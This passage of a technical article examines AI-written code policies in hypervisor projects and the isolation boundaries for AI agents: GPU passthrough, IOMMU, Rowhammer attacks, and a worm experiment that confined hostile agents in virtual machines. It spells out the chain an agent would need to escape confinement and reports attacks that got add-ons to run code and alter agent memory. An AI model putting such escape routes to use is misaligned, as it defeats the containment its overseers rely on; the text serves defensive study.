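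Having models review code would reduce the maintainers' workload, but the reviewer may share the author's blind spots, which would make the review much less useful. As a hypothetical example, suppose some code contains 100 security mistakes and an independent reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving 10. If the model that wrote the code also reviews it and can't see half of its own mistakes, it misses those 50 and another 5 of the rest, leaving 55.

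The Linux rules advise having the model write a fix in the same session in which it found the bug, because its earlier reasoning is still available and the fix tends to be better. But the model may also carry any misunderstanding of the bug into the fix. A test that triggers the bug guards against this, since the result doesn't depend on the model's analysis. The rules also let the model confirm a fix by repeating its whole analysis, which is a much weaker check.

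In reply to Bonzini, the QEMU developer Peter Maydell raised a problem with using a model to write comments and documentation. Ideally, these record what the developers meant the code to do. If a model derives them from the code, it will describe bugs as intended behaviour, and a reviewer will have nothing to compare the code with. Formal verification has the same weakness if a model writes the specification from the code.

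The projects whose code ends up in a hypervisor's TCB have responded differently to AI-generated code. In June, Xen adopted rules that follow those of Linux (Zuschlag, 2026, *docs/process*). Qubes OS's *Guidance on using AI in Contributions* requires contributors to disclose any use of AI. A proposed change to the *docs* of libvirt, a set of tools for managing virtual machines, would reject all AI-generated contributions.

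| Project | Status | AI-written contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, including KVM | In force | Allowed if a person reviews and signs them; the assistant may not send anything itself |
| Xen | In force | Allowed if a person reviews and signs them and names the tool and model version |
| Qubes OS | In force | Allowed if the contributor discloses the use of AI and takes responsibility |
| QEMU | Proposed in May 2026 | Tests, documentation, mechanical changes and fixes of up to 20 lines; anything else by agreement with a maintainer |
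| libvirt | Proposed | Declined |

A signature shows who is responsible for a patch, but not whether that person understood it. QEMU's size limit would do more to keep the work manageable, although Bonzini's first concern was that a model might reproduce copyrighted code. A short patch can still be dangerous, since a mistake can be as small as the check missing from tapdisk, which would fit on one line.

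If researchers discover that a certain model version tends to make a certain mistake, Xen's maintainers could search the tags for every patch that names that version. Linux gave up this option when it dropped model names from its tag, which now says only "LLM". Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, called the names free advertising that added little or no useful information. The discussion of his patch also mentions at least one maintainer who removed the tags altogether, so the tags can't be used to measure how much of the kernel AI has written.

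### GPUs and direct memory access

A guest that runs its own model normally needs a GPU. The simplest way to provide one is passthrough, in which the hypervisor gives the guest direct control of the physical card. The guest's driver then programs the card, which fetches its instructions and data through DMA.

When a guest drives a GPU directly, the IOMMU translates the addresses that the card uses. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), this translation is what makes direct access possible. The IOMMU is also the only thing that stops a hostile guest from ordering the card to copy the host's memory, so it and the code that configures it are in the TCB of everything else on the machine. The GPU's driver isn't, because it runs inside the guest and can reach only what the guest can reach.

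An appendix to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes how researchers confined hostile agents in 33 KVM/QEMU virtual machines, five of which had a GPU through passthrough. No other device shared a GPU's IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices that an IOMMU can isolate. To reach the internet through the GPU, an agent would have had to defeat the IOMMU, use DMA to take over the host, and then change the host's firewall. The researchers still thought passthrough weakened the boundary, and they write that cloud providers avoid it for untrusted work.

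The GPUs were also one reason the researchers had to keep QEMU, which is much larger than a minimal, Firecracker-style program. Needing a GPU can therefore add far more emulation code to the host than one would expect from the GPU alone.

When the host drives the GPU itself, for example to share it among containers, the driver runs in the host's kernel and becomes part of the TCB. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) list the other privileged parts of an Nvidia GPU: a small processor on the card that runs its own firmware, and a memory unit that keeps programs on the card apart. They used Rowhammer to corrupt the tables this unit relies on, which gave an ordinary GPU program access to all of the card's memory.

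The IOMMU still confined the card to the memory that the driver had shared with it, but the driver trusted the data there. Lin and colleagues changed that data to make the driver write to other parts of the kernel, and they gained root on the host. An IOMMU limits where a device can write, but it can't check whether the contents are safe for the driver to use.

The attack worked on one model of card, with its error-correcting memory switched off. Switching it on can slow the card by up to 10% and take up 6% of its memory, and the researchers found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with error correction off. Under passthrough, the same attack would presumably give the attacker control of only the guest's own kernel, which an agent with root already has.

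Giving every guest its own GPU is expensive. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024) describes several ways to share one, each of which relies on different components to isolate the guests.

| Method | What the guest gets | What keeps guests apart |
|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | The whole card | The IOMMU |
| SR-IOV | A virtual card, one of several that the real one provides | The IOMMU, the card's hardware and firmware, and the host's driver for the card |
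| API remoting | A library that sends its GPU commands to the host | The host's GPU driver and the software that handles the commands |

The paper describes SR-IOV as more secure because it isolates the virtual cards from one another. This may be true compared with API remoting, where a hostile guest can send commands to the host's driver. Compared with passthrough, however, SR-IOV adds the card's firmware to the code that has to separate the guests. Passthrough relies less on that firmware, though the host still has to clear the card properly before giving it to another guest.

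A GPU also enlarges the TCB of a confidential VM. On AMD's chips, the IOMMU normally blocks devices from a guest's private memory, since a hostile hypervisor could otherwise use a device to read it. Asad and colleagues describe a newer option, Trusted I/O, in which the guest checks the device's identity and firmware before giving it direct access to private memory. The device and its firmware are then trusted with the guest's secrets.

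An agent can often do without a GPU because its model can run on another machine. In the worm experiment, a forwarding program passed the agents' prompts to such a model and returned only the generated text. The program gave the agents no access to files or a shell. With this setup, the agent's guest needs no device that uses DMA and can run under Firecracker. The model's server still has to handle hostile prompts, but it needs no rights over the agent's host.

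### Smaller cores and smaller privileges

Putting the model, the filter or the administrator in a separate component doesn't by itself make the TCB smaller. Nanobot, one of the agent programs that Pirch and colleagues tested, has a core of fewer than 6,000 lines and leaves most of its functions to separate tools. Seven of their 16 attacks on it succeeded, including one in which an add-on downloaded and ran new code and another in which an add-on altered the agent's memory.

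Nanobot blocked all five attacks on sandboxing, including attempts to steal passwords and overwrite the agent's code, but the researchers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default. Restricting what the tools could reach probably did more to stop these attacks than keeping the core small. Pirch and colleagues warn that moving functions out of a core improves security only if the new components have fewer privileges and something checks their interactions with the core. Otherwise, they write, the system "merely relocates complexity without reducing authority".
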